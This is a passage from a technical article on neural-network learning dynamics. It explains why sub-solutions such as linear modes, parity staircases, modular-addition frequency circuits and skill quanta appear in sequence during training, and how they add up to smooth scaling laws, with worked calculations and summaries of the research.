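| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 6 | $d^5$ | $10^{15}$ |

Adding a three-bit term to the six-bit parity makes learning about a billion times faster, since the network can learn those three bits first and then the other three. In an experiment with 100 input bits and 300 hidden units, the target was $x_1$ plus the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the four terms in that order, and the three products took roughly $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, as expected for leaps of 4, 4 and 5 new bits.

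Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result than the conjecture. Their proof covers two-layer networks learning certain polynomials of Gaussian inputs, trained one layer at a time with limits on the size of the first layer's weights. It shows separate plateaus only if each leap is larger than the one before. The conjecture itself excludes a small set of degenerate targets. It also assumes fair, independent bits, so the leap may overstate how hard it is to learn a parity of biased bits.

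A staircase target has its intermediate steps built in, but a trainer can also supply them. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, considered the parity of $d/2$ hidden bits out of $d$, which gradient-based training cannot learn efficiently from the final answers alone. They proved that the number of training steps grows only polynomially with $d$ if a recurrent network (one that reads its input step by step) also gets a training signal for the intermediate results, which are the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on.

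### Many skills with different frequencies

The modes of a linear network are independent by assumption, while the terms of a staircase depend on one another. Real networks presumably contain both arrangements, and they also share hidden units between tasks. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) asked why such a network might still behave as if its skills were independent.

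Their task combines many parity problems. Part of each input names the problem to solve, and the rest is a string of bits in which that problem has its own three relevant positions. Problem $k$, which they call a skill, turns up with a frequency $P_k$ proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Their model has the skills built in and only has to turn them up:

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_kb_k\,g_k(x)$$

Here $g_k$ gives the right parity, as $\pm1$, on inputs that ask for skill $k$, and zero on all others. No input involves two skills, so the loss again splits into separate terms. If $S$ is the size of the right output and the learning rate is part of the unit of time, the strength $R_k=a_kb_k$ follows

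$$R_k(t)=\frac{S}{1+\big(S/R_k(0)-1\big)\,e^{-2P_kSt}}$$

This is the learning curve of a deep linear mode, slowed by the factor $P_k$. With $\alpha=0.6$, the second skill takes three times as long to learn as the first, and the fifth takes 13 times as long.

Nam and colleagues compared this with an ordinary two-layer network of 1,000 hidden units, which had to learn the parities itself. When trained on one skill, the network learned 22 times more slowly than the model. After correcting only for this difference in speed, the model predicted when each of five skills would appear in the network as it trained on all five at once. The times at which skills appeared in a transformer also followed the predicted power of $k$. The two-layer network took longer than the model to perfect each skill, because several hidden units contribute to one parity and some of them learn slowly.

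The network's skills share a hidden layer, so its architecture doesn't make them independent. Nam and colleagues speculate that the skills still develop separately because the network learns them at different times. In their account, the weights that a rare skill will need hardly change while the network learns a frequent one. When those weights do start to change, the network already answers the frequent inputs almost correctly, so those inputs produce little gradient. Each skill therefore grows while the rest of the network is nearly still, and its learning curve looks as it would if the network were learning that skill alone.

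The argument requires one skill to be nearly complete before the next begins. Suppose that skill $k$ has to rise from 5% to 95% of its final strength before skill $k+1$ reaches 5%, with $\alpha=0.6$. According to the formulas, the starting strength then has to be below about 1/345 of the final strength for the first and second skills. For the tenth and eleventh, it has to be below about $10^{-17}$ of the final strength, because their frequencies differ by only 16%. Under a power law, the argument can therefore cover only the few most frequent skills, while the learning of rarer neighbouring skills overlaps in time.

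Each parity in the experiment also has its own relevant bits, so learning one skill was unlikely to help the network learn another. If the network could reuse a feature from an early skill in a later one, as it does with the digit reader in the parcel example, it would learn the later skill sooner. It could then learn the two skills at well-separated times even though learning the second relied on the first.

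### Other architectures

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) look for a common mechanism behind these cases. They treat a layer as a sum of units, where a unit can be a hidden neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides over an image). A layer with two units can compute the same function as a layer with one if the second unit's weights are zero. The best solution with one unit is therefore also a point where the wider network's gradient is zero, and under mild conditions it is a saddle. Training that starts exactly on certain paths to such a point also stays on them. For example, two units with equal weights receive equal updates and stay equal, so the layer continues to behave as if it were narrower. Training that stays close to these paths uses one more unit, or a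 few more, after each plateau.

Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why training would stay close to them. In linear networks, the reason is the data. Directions with a stronger correlation between input and output grow faster, in all units at once. In linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax, the reason is the starting weights. A unit grows faster as it gets larger, roughly as in $dv/dt=v^2$, whose solution is $v(t)=1/(1/v_0-t)$. If one unit starts 10% larger than another, at 0.011 instead of 0.010, it reaches 1 when the other is still at 0.099.

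The two explanations make different predictions, and simulations matched both. Adding hidden units did not make a linear network learn faster, while adding heads to linear attention shortened its plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. Making all the correlations equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened those in linear attention.

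In Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), *Alternating Gradient Flows*, the same kind of learning becomes a procedure that predicts when each drop occurs and how large it is. It applies to two-layer networks with very small starting weights and divides the hidden units into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero. The active units determine the residual $r(x)$, the part of the target that the network still gets wrong. A dormant unit with output $f_i$ has the utility

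$$U_i=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\,r(x)\rangle\big]$$

which measures how well its output matches the residual. Each dormant unit quickly turns towards the direction of highest utility and then slowly grows. When the first one becomes large enough to affect the output, it joins the active units, which together lower the loss as far as they can. This leaves a new residual, and the cycle starts again.

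In this account, dormant units do not influence one another, but all of them respond to what the active units have already learned. A sub-solution's arrival time is therefore independent of the other sub-solutions only if learning them leaves its share of the residual unchanged, as it does for whitened modes. What the network has learned is also not always permanent, which qualifies the simple picture in which gradient descent finds a circuit and mostly keeps it. In a diagonal linear network, where each input's coefficient is the product of its own two weights, a coefficient that needs to change sign after another becomes active must first return to zero.

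Proofs of this behaviour remain limited. Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches gradient descent for diagonal linear networks as the starting weights shrink to zero, and they conjecture the same for fully connected linear networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resting points and paths exist in deep networks too, but analyse the speed of learning only for two layers. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the first escape from the saddle at zero in deep networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Along the best escape route, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$'s weight matrix exceeds the others by a factor of at least $\ell^{1/4}$, so the deeper layers tend towards rank 1. How training continues after that is unproved, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists the complete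 sequence in deeper networks as an open problem.

### What breaks the sequence

**Large starting weights** are the easiest way to lose the order. The two modes with strengths 4 and 1 illustrate this:

| Starting strength | Strong mode half learned | Weak mode half learned | Weak mode's progress when the strong mode is at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 | under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 1.4% |
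| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 32% |

In the last row, the weak mode is a third complete when the strong one is nearly finished, and the plateau between them has disappeared. The modes are still independent, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence against separate learning. Large starting weights can also lead to plateaus. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights, which already behaved like a narrower network. The loss fell immediately, with no initial plateau, and then went through plateaus and drops as usual. Plateaus seem to depend on whether the starting weights are close to those of a network too narrow for the task, and large random weights almost never are.

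**Similar strengths** have the same effect in linear networks. If modes of strength 1.1 and 1 both start at 0.001, they reach their halfway points at times 3.18 and 3.45, but each takes about 2 units of time to rise from 10% to 90%, so their drops in loss merge into one. For the stronger mode to reach 90% before the weaker one reaches 10%, both would have to start at about $10^{-20}$, far below anything used in practice. The optimiser can also equalise the speeds at which modes are learned, as Muon does.

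**Shared weights** can merge even modes of very different strength. Let the modes of strength 4 and 1 have a common first factor $c$, like the shared digit reader in the parcel example, and separate second factors $b_1$ and $b_2$. The loss is $½(4-cb_1)^2+½(1-cb_2)^2$, and gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=b_1(4-cb_1)+b_2(1-cb_2),\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=c\,(4-cb_1),\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=c\,(1-cb_2)$$

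While all three factors are small, $b_1$ grows four times as fast as $b_2$. The two modes' targets have the same ratio, so the modes are learned together, in a single drop in the loss. If their combined strength $c\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}$ starts at 0.001, both are half learned at about time 1.01. When the weak mode had its own weights, it wasn't half learned until 3.45.

Sharing doesn't always speed up learning. Modes that overlap in the hidden units of a linear network compete for those units, and in simulations by Saxe and colleagues, this caused the modes to be learned later than the formula predicts. In a staircase, the terms share the weight on bit 1, and this preserves their order because the later terms can't be learned until that weight has grown.

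## Why greedy search favours combinations of simple circuits

When a network could solve a task in several ways, the order in which it learns things affects which solution it ends up with. Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery turned this into a prediction in their 2023 essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*. A prior weights possible solutions before the data come in, and theirs gives most weight to solutions that gradient descent can learn in small pieces that are each useful on their own.

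The argument starts from the update rule, which moves the weights towards whatever lowers the loss now. Once a circuit works, refining it or adding to it is easier than replacing it with something better, so most circuits should survive. Vaintrob and Panickssery picture each circuit as a valley in the loss, with training searching along the floor of one valley until it reaches the next. They allow that a network may overwrite old circuits if it runs out of free weights. In small models, and in models whose training stopped before the loss had settled, they saw large circuits mostly last to the end of training.

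Suppose one algorithm consists of two circuits, each of which has 10 parameters to get right and lowers the loss by itself. Another algorithm reaches the same loss with one indivisible circuit of 15 parameters. Vaintrob and Panickssery expect training to find the two-circuit algorithm, even though the other has fewer parameters to get right.

### The cost of the search

Blind guessing gives a rough idea of the difference. If each parameter has ten possible settings, the numbers of tries are:

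| Solution | Parameters in total | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits of 10, found one after the other | 20 | $2\times10^{10}$ |
| One indivisible circuit of 11 | 11 | $10^{11}$ |
| One indivisible circuit of 15 | 15 | $10^{15}$ |
| Two circuits of 10 that help only together | 20 | $10^{20}$ |

The separable pair takes 50,000 times fewer tries than the 15-parameter circuit, and fewer even than an indivisible circuit of 11 parameters. For pieces of sizes $n_1,n_2,\dots$, the search takes $\sum_i 10^{n_i}$ tries, so the number of tries depends heavily on the size of the largest piece and hardly at all on the total size.

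Gradient descent, however, follows slopes rather than guessing. In the rank-1 matrix model, two vectors of 100 numbers each have $10^{200}$ joint settings on this count, yet gradient descent finds a solution quickly because it gets a slope for every number at once. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Learning gets steeply harder with the number of pieces that get no useful signal until all are in place, as the staircase functions showed. The argument still holds if "10" and "15" count such pieces.

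The analogy also depends on each circuit having a single correct setting, but a wide network has many places where the same circuit could form. Vaintrob and Panickssery acknowledge that how easily a solution is learned depends on both its size and the shape of the loss around it.

### Simplicity and speed

A simplicity prior ranks these two algorithms in the opposite order. If each extra parameter divides a solution's weight by ten, the 15-parameter circuit has a weight of $10^{-15}$ and the pair has a weight of $10^{-20}$, so the single circuit is 100,000 times more likely. Vaintrob and Panickssery respond to the volume argument for such a prior by saying that a search guided by the local slope can settle on an incremental improvement without reaching the simplest solution. They expect networks to look more like collections of shallow circuits and rules of thumb than like one compact algorithm.

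Speed priors, which also penalise running time, come closer to the low-hanging fruit prior, but the term has two meanings. One kind of speed prior differs from a simplicity prior only for programs with enormous running times. The other penalises depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and so favours circuits that run in parallel. The low-hanging fruit prior resembles this second kind but still allows deep algorithms, since components that build on one another could form a long chain of steps.

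### Redundant digits and patterns

Vaintrob and Panickssery tested their prediction about redundant circuits on images that combined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset with a 4×4 pattern. The digit and pattern in each image had the same label, from 0 to 9, so a network could use either to classify the image. Both solutions had effective parameter counts of around 100. The network learned them at comparable rates, and the digit circuit seemed more stable.

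They then moved the trained weights in directions that preserved one circuit and disabled the other. Steering towards digits left the digit circuit's loss almost unchanged and made the pattern circuit's loss high. The loss on the combined task rose noticeably, though it was still about ten times lower than the disabled circuit's loss. They were surprised, because they had expected that losing a redundant circuit would not raise the loss.

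A toy calculation explains the rise. Suppose each circuit gives the right label with near certainty on 90% of images and guesses among ten labels on the rest, and that the hard images for one circuit are independent of those for the other. A blind guess among ten labels has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10\approx2.30$. If the network adds the two circuits' scores, only images that are hard for both still cause a loss:

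$$L_{\text{one}}=0.1\,\ln 10\approx0.23,\qquad L_{\text{both}}=0.01\,\ln 10\approx0.023$$

Disabling one circuit therefore multiplies the loss by ten, although accuracy falls only from 99.1% to 91%. Whichever circuit is added first lowers the loss by 2.07, and the second lowers it by only 0.21. If both circuits failed on the same images, the second would add nothing.

The experiment is good evidence that networks learn redundant circuits, but weaker evidence for greedy search. A whole-solution account that trades the length of a solution against the length of the encoded data could also favour learning both circuits. On MNIST's 60,000 training images, the toy calculation's second circuit would save about 18,000 bits, while storing 100 parameters at 32 bits each takes 3,200 bits. A better test would check whether networks learn a separable solution rather than a smaller indivisible one with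 the same loss, as in the example of 20 parameters against 15.

### Sloped canyons

In the steering results, Vaintrob and Panickssery also found that the loss formed an ordinary bowl close to the trained weights. The directions belonging to the two circuits did not stand out there, since moving towards a single circuit raised the loss about as steeply as moving along the ten or so most sharply curved directions. Farther out, each circuit had its own canyon, where the loss rose in every direction across the canyon and fell along its floor towards the bowl.

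A simple formula has the same shape. Let $x$ be how much of the pattern circuit is missing, $y$ how much of the digit circuit is missing, and

$$L=x^2y^2+\varepsilon\,(x^2+y^2)$$

The first term matters only when both circuits are incomplete, and the second adds a small cost for each gap. Gradient descent then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2-y^2)=-4\varepsilon\,(x^2-y^2)$$

If $\varepsilon=0$, the canyons are flat and the difference $x^2-y^2$ never changes. Training that starts at $x=1$ and $y=0.5$ completes the digit circuit and then stops with $x$ at about 0.87. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the difference shrinks like $e^{-0.4t}$, so training completes the digit circuit first and then, slowly, the pattern circuit.

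The slope matters because it allows a network to learn one circuit after the other. In flat canyons, the first circuit to finish would remove the signal for the other, so a network could get both only by learning them together. However, the measurements describe the landscape around a finished network, and the path that training took through it is an inference.

### One circuit per frequency

The other test case in the essay is modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock: 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. For a modulus $p$, the network has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer did this for $p=113$:

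1. The embedding places each number on a circle, turning $a$ into $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$ with $w_k=2\pi k/p$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence from 0 to $p$ goes round the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, for example $\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$.
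3. The output weights turn these into a score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$. This score is highest at the right answer.
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Adding the circuits' outputs at the end makes up for the weakness of each circuit. With one frequency and a weight of 1, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, so the lead is easily lost. The transformer used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a weight of 1 each, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

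The network also processes each frequency largely separately. Of the 512 MLP units, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency, and the output weights of each group of units sharing a frequency carried only that frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

It is less clear whether each circuit can do the task alone. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept only some of the circles in trained networks with two hidden layers. With one circle the networks failed at the task, with two the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. So the circuits are complementary parts of a solution more than full substitutes for one another, although the essay calls them redundant.

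### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Researchers have since disagreed about what each frequency's circuit computes. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the procedure above the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}2\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}2,\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}2\Big)$$

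so it lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on $a+b$. Like a slice of pizza, the region around that line identifies the answer. The scores become

$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}2\Big)\Big|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

When $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is near the centre and all the scores are close to zero. A circle with another frequency puts the same two numbers at different angles, so it can give useful scores where the first does not. In a transformer with constant attention and $p=59$, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The toy calculation with digits and patterns also assumed that circuits fail on different inputs.

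Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the isolated circles' scores in this network, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A transformer with ordinary, trainable attention looked more like a Clock, and some networks seemed to run several procedures in parallel. The researchers concluded that small changes in architecture or starting weights can lead to different algorithms.

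Two later papers dispute this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A frequency that divides the modulus can sort numbers exactly by remainder. Other frequencies sort them only approximately, by grouping numbers that lie close together on the frequency's circle. For each frequency, the right answer shares a group with several wrong ones, and combining frequencies eliminates the wrong ones.

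McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For $p=113$, their bound implies that four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above a tenth of the top score. A single frequency can solve the task, but only with a tiny lead, and training rarely produces this solution.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They reanalysed networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation within a frequency's first-layer units, and the points plotted along those directions formed the filled disc of the Pizza. Statistics from hundreds of further networks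 showed almost no difference between those with constant attention and those with trainable attention.

In all the accounts, units that share a frequency form groups whose outputs are added at the end, so the dispute hardly affects the case that the network is built from parts. But it does show how uncertain the description of a part can be, even on a task this small. The number of parts depends on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learn all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. They also found that adding a trainable embedding or another hidden layer reduces this number to a handful, but they don't know why.

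### Circuits that arrive in pairs

Vaintrob and Panickssery watched circles appear in the embeddings of their own modular addition network. The circuits formed in sequence, but often two or three formed at once or very close together. They saw this as a problem for a purely greedy picture, under which they expected circuits to form as a Poisson process, one at a time at random, independent moments, with close pairs unlikely.

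Chance alone often produces close pairs. If five circuits form at random moments, the probability that at least two form less than a twentieth of the whole period apart is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. Vaintrob and Panickssery did no statistical analysis, so it's hard to say whether their network had more close pairs than chance would produce.

Later theory suggests a better reason to doubt the Poisson picture, which is that the searches for different circuits overlap in time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with small starting weights, all frequencies grow in parallel inside every hidden unit. The frequency that starts largest, with its input and output weights best aligned, accelerates and comes to dominate that unit. Units with the same frequency but different phases then cancel one another's errors, which He and colleagues describe as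 a majority vote.

Circuits that form in parallel can arrive in bunches even if each arrives separately. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) proves this for a simplified network with complex-number weights, trained on all pairs of inputs. The random starting weights give each pairing of a unit with a frequency its own arrival time. In the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero, the network learns pairings in order of arrival time, skipping any whose unit or frequency is already taken. Each learned pairing lowers the loss by the same amount.

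The network learns the frequencies closer together in time as the modulus grows. For $p=128$ and 128 units, the formula of Yarotsky and colleagues implies that the loss falls from 80% to 20% of its starting value in about a quarter of the time it takes to reach 50%. The network learns roughly 77 of the 128 frequencies in that interval. Pairs and triples are therefore compatible with greedy learning, as long as all the candidates start growing at the same time.

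With real-number weights, a network seems to learn even a single frequency in stages. Yarotsky and colleagues show that the best approximation to a frequency leaves three quarters of its loss with one unit, one quarter with two and none with three. In a run with $p=5$, the stages of two frequencies alternated, and they conjecture that this alternation is general. If so, a drop in the loss need not mean that a circuit is complete, and a frequency's circuit is not atomic, because part of it lowers the loss before the rest is learned.

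The data can also affect the order in which a network learns frequencies. Kunin and colleagues represented the input numbers by a pattern made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and their network learned the frequencies in steps. In the usual set-up all frequencies are equally strong, so random differences in the starting weights have much more influence on the order.

Some pairs may have a different origin. Zhong and colleagues noticed that each main Pizza circle had a companion circle. Numbers that were nearly opposite each other on the main circle lay close together on its companion. They conjecture that the companions form early in training to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay later makes them unimportant. In the finished network, the three companions together reached only 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the three main circles. If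 the conjecture is right, the companions are not learned separately, because they form in response to the main circles' weaknesses.

### Circuits that do not last

Modular addition also tests the assumption that circuits persist. All the possible circles are faintly present in the random starting weights, but only three to five survived in the networks of Ding and colleagues, which were trained with strong weight decay. Circles that started stronger were more likely to survive, and a simple classifier using each circle's strength and growth at the fourth training step predicted which ones would survive with 83.8% accuracy. Linear equations fitted to the growth curves suggested that some circles helped each other and others competed. So the fact that circuits work separately in the finished network doesn't prove that they developed independently.

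Training can also remove a whole solution. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied saw 30% of the possible pairs in training and first memorised them. It later showed grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training data. The frequency circuits grew between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the training loss stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution, and the network succeeded on new pairs only at that point.

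This is a clear exception to the claim that circuits mostly persist once found. It also complicates the idea that gradient descent takes whatever lowers the loss now, because the loss on the training data was already close to zero while the circuits formed. During that period, the sum of squared weights fell, which is the quantity that weight decay pushes down. Without weight decay or other regularisation, these networks did not grok. The greedy account can still fit this result if "loss" includes the penalty on large weights, but the search then has a built-in bias towards small weights, which brings it closer to a simplicity prior.

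The memorising stage itself looks greedy. In experiments by He and colleagues, a network first learned the pairs that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero. It learned those pairs afterwards.

### A prior without a formula

The low-hanging fruit prior still lacks an exact definition. On Discord, a reader asked Vaintrob how to build sequential learning into the prior. Vaintrob replied that they had no explicit complexity measure. The closest they had come was a variant of a training penalty that encourages modular networks in toy tasks. The reader objected that this penalty seems to concern only locality within a layer. It might favour an ensemble of features, but it would not account for the way training builds features from earlier to later layers, keeping a change only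 if it improves the loss. The reader suggested a smoothness condition instead, which would in effect add up the paths that gradient descent could take.

The guessing calculation points to one possible measure. List the steps in which a network could assemble a solution, let $n_i$ be the number of new pieces that step $i$ has to get right together, and take the cheapest order:

$$C=\min_{\text{orders}}\ \sum_i m^{\,n_i}$$

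Here $m$ is the penalty factor for each extra piece. Reusing an earlier feature adds no penalty, so this measure would account for what the network has already learned. For targets made of products of bits, the leap measures much the same thing. For a language model, though, nobody can list the pieces in advance or say which combinations lower the loss.

A formal measure should probably not assume that learning runs from earlier layers to later ones. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition, the last layer typically becomes visibly organised before the embeddings settle. In He and colleagues' two-layer networks, each unit's input and output weights aligned as both grew, so neither layer had to finish before the other could start.

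## How many sudden steps can add up to a smooth loss curve

Large language models improve very regularly. When developers train a series of networks with more and more parameters or data, the loss follows a power law: each tenfold increase cuts the avoidable part of the loss by the same fraction. Many of the sub-solutions described so far formed abruptly instead, after long plateaus. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for both to be true. Their quantization hypothesis has three parts:

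1. Predicting text takes a large number of quanta, each a separate skill or piece of knowledge that a network either has or lacks.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law.

### From frequencies to a power law

Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and number the quanta from the most to the least used. A random prediction needs quantum $k$ with probability

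$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)},\qquad \zeta(1+\alpha)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha>0$, and $\zeta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Let the loss on a prediction be $b$ while the network lacks the quantum and $a$ once it has it. A network with the first $K$ quanta then has the average loss

$$L_K=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>K}p_k\;\approx\; a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

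because the sum is close to the integral $\int_K^\infty k^{-(1+\alpha)}dk=K^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.4$ this gives:

| Quanta learned | Avoidable loss left | Share of it that the next quantum removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 18% |
| 10 | 31% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.04% |

In general, after a network has learned $K$ quanta, the next one removes about $\alpha/K$ of the remaining loss. Every step is sudden, but after the first few dozen, the steps are too small to see in the total loss.

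To connect this with measured scaling laws, Michaud and colleagues had to work out how many quanta a network can learn with a given number of parameters, training examples or training steps. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $K$ grows in proportion to the network's size, and the loss falls with exponent $\alpha$. If a network needs some fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, a dataset of size $D$ is enough for about $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ quanta, and the exponent is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The exponent for training steps is the same if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$. For $\alpha=0.4$, ten times the parameters would remove 60% of the avoidable loss, and ten times the data would remove 48%.

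"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested this on 500 sparse parity problems with frequencies set by $\alpha=0.4$. The loss on each problem fell suddenly, while the total loss fell smoothly but faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 in training steps instead of 0.29. The time to learn a problem of frequency $p_k$ also scaled as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of the predicted $p_k^{-1}$, but this would raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. Part of the remaining gap may come from the limited number of problems, since the loss approaches zero as the network nears the last of them.

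The evidence from language models was weaker. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so halving it would take about 4,200 times as many quanta. That exponent implies that the frequencies of quanta fall with rank as $k^{-1.083}$. To check this prediction, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of the models' predictions by the similarity of their gradients. Group sizes fell roughly as $k^{-1.24}$, a rough match, but they put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more. The same method had also given 1.1 on the parity problems, where the true exponent was 1.4.

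Other researchers have since built on the model but have not settled whether quanta exist. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a law in which the benefit of a larger network depends on how much unique data is available. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a network design that can express more kinds of computation might also improve faster with scale. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the model for typically treating skills as independent contributions that add up.

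### Demand, complexity and prerequisites

In September 2026, Minniti and colleagues revised the theory so that the order of learning depends on more than frequency. They call the probability that a random example needs quantum $q$ its demand, $p_q$. To build $q$, training has to move the weights some distance $d_q$ in a particular direction. Examples that need $q$ push the weights that way with an average strength $s_q$, and the theory assumes that the others contribute nothing on average. With a learning rate $\eta$, one step covers a distance of about $\eta p_q s_q$, so the time to learn $q$ is

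$$T_q\approx\frac{d_q}{\eta\,p_q\,s_q}=\frac{\kappa_q}{\eta\,p_q},\qquad \kappa_q=\frac{d_q}{s_q}$$

A quantum's conditional complexity, $\kappa_q$, depends on what the network has already learned. The quantum's priority is its demand divided by its conditional complexity, $\omega_q=p_q/\kappa_q$.

Suppose that half of all examples need quantum B and a tenth need quantum A. B has a complexity of 200 in an untrained network but only 20 once the network has learned A, while A has a complexity of 10. With $\eta=1$, A takes 100 steps to learn and B alone would take 400. The network learns A first, even though fewer examples need it, and learns B about 40 steps later.

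A network may be unable to learn some quanta until it has learned others. These prerequisites form a partial order, so some pairs must be learned in a fixed sequence, while others can be learned in either order. The theory predicts that the network will next learn the highest-priority quantum among the unlearned ones whose prerequisites have all been learned.

The theory's weak point is the complexity $\kappa_q$. Anyone can choose a value that matches an observed learning time, so the theory predicts the order of learning only if we can measure complexity independently.

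The partial order also suggests where the power law in the frequencies comes from, which the 2023 theory simply assumed. Many tasks use a basic skill such as recognising a noun phrase, while specialised skills are numerous but individually rare. If each level of specialisation has $\rho$ times as many quanta as the level before, and each is needed $\beta$ times less often, then

$$\alpha=\log_\rho\beta-1$$

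If each level has twice as many quanta as the one before, and each quantum is needed 2.3 times less often, $\alpha$ is about 0.2. However, specialised quanta may take up more parameters. If the number of parameters needed for the quantum of rank $k$ grows as $k^{\delta}$, the loss falls with exponent $\alpha/(1+\delta)$. A measured exponent of 0.2 could then mean $\alpha=0.2$ if all quanta need the same number of parameters, or $\alpha=0.4$ if the number is proportional to rank. Minniti and colleagues accept that a scaling curve alone cannot establish their mechanism.

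### Order and exponents in parity tasks

To test the effect of demand alone, researchers trained a small network on 64 parity tasks, each with two relevant bits from a shared pool of 32. The $r$-th most common task appeared with frequency proportional to $1/r$. Each task's loss dropped at its own time, and the frequency-weighted total loss fell over a transition 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks first. The Spearman rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that it learned the tasks exactly in order of frequency. The correlation was weaker in four repeat runs with new starting weights or new task frequencies, ranging from −0.63 to −0.77. So even among tasks of the same form, something besides frequency affects the order.

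For the exponents, Minniti and colleagues arranged parity tasks in trees, with most tasks building on others, and set the demands to give three values of $\alpha$:

| Chosen $\alpha$ | Fitted exponent, parameters | Predicted exponent, data | Fitted exponent, data | Earlier half of the data fit | Later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
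| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

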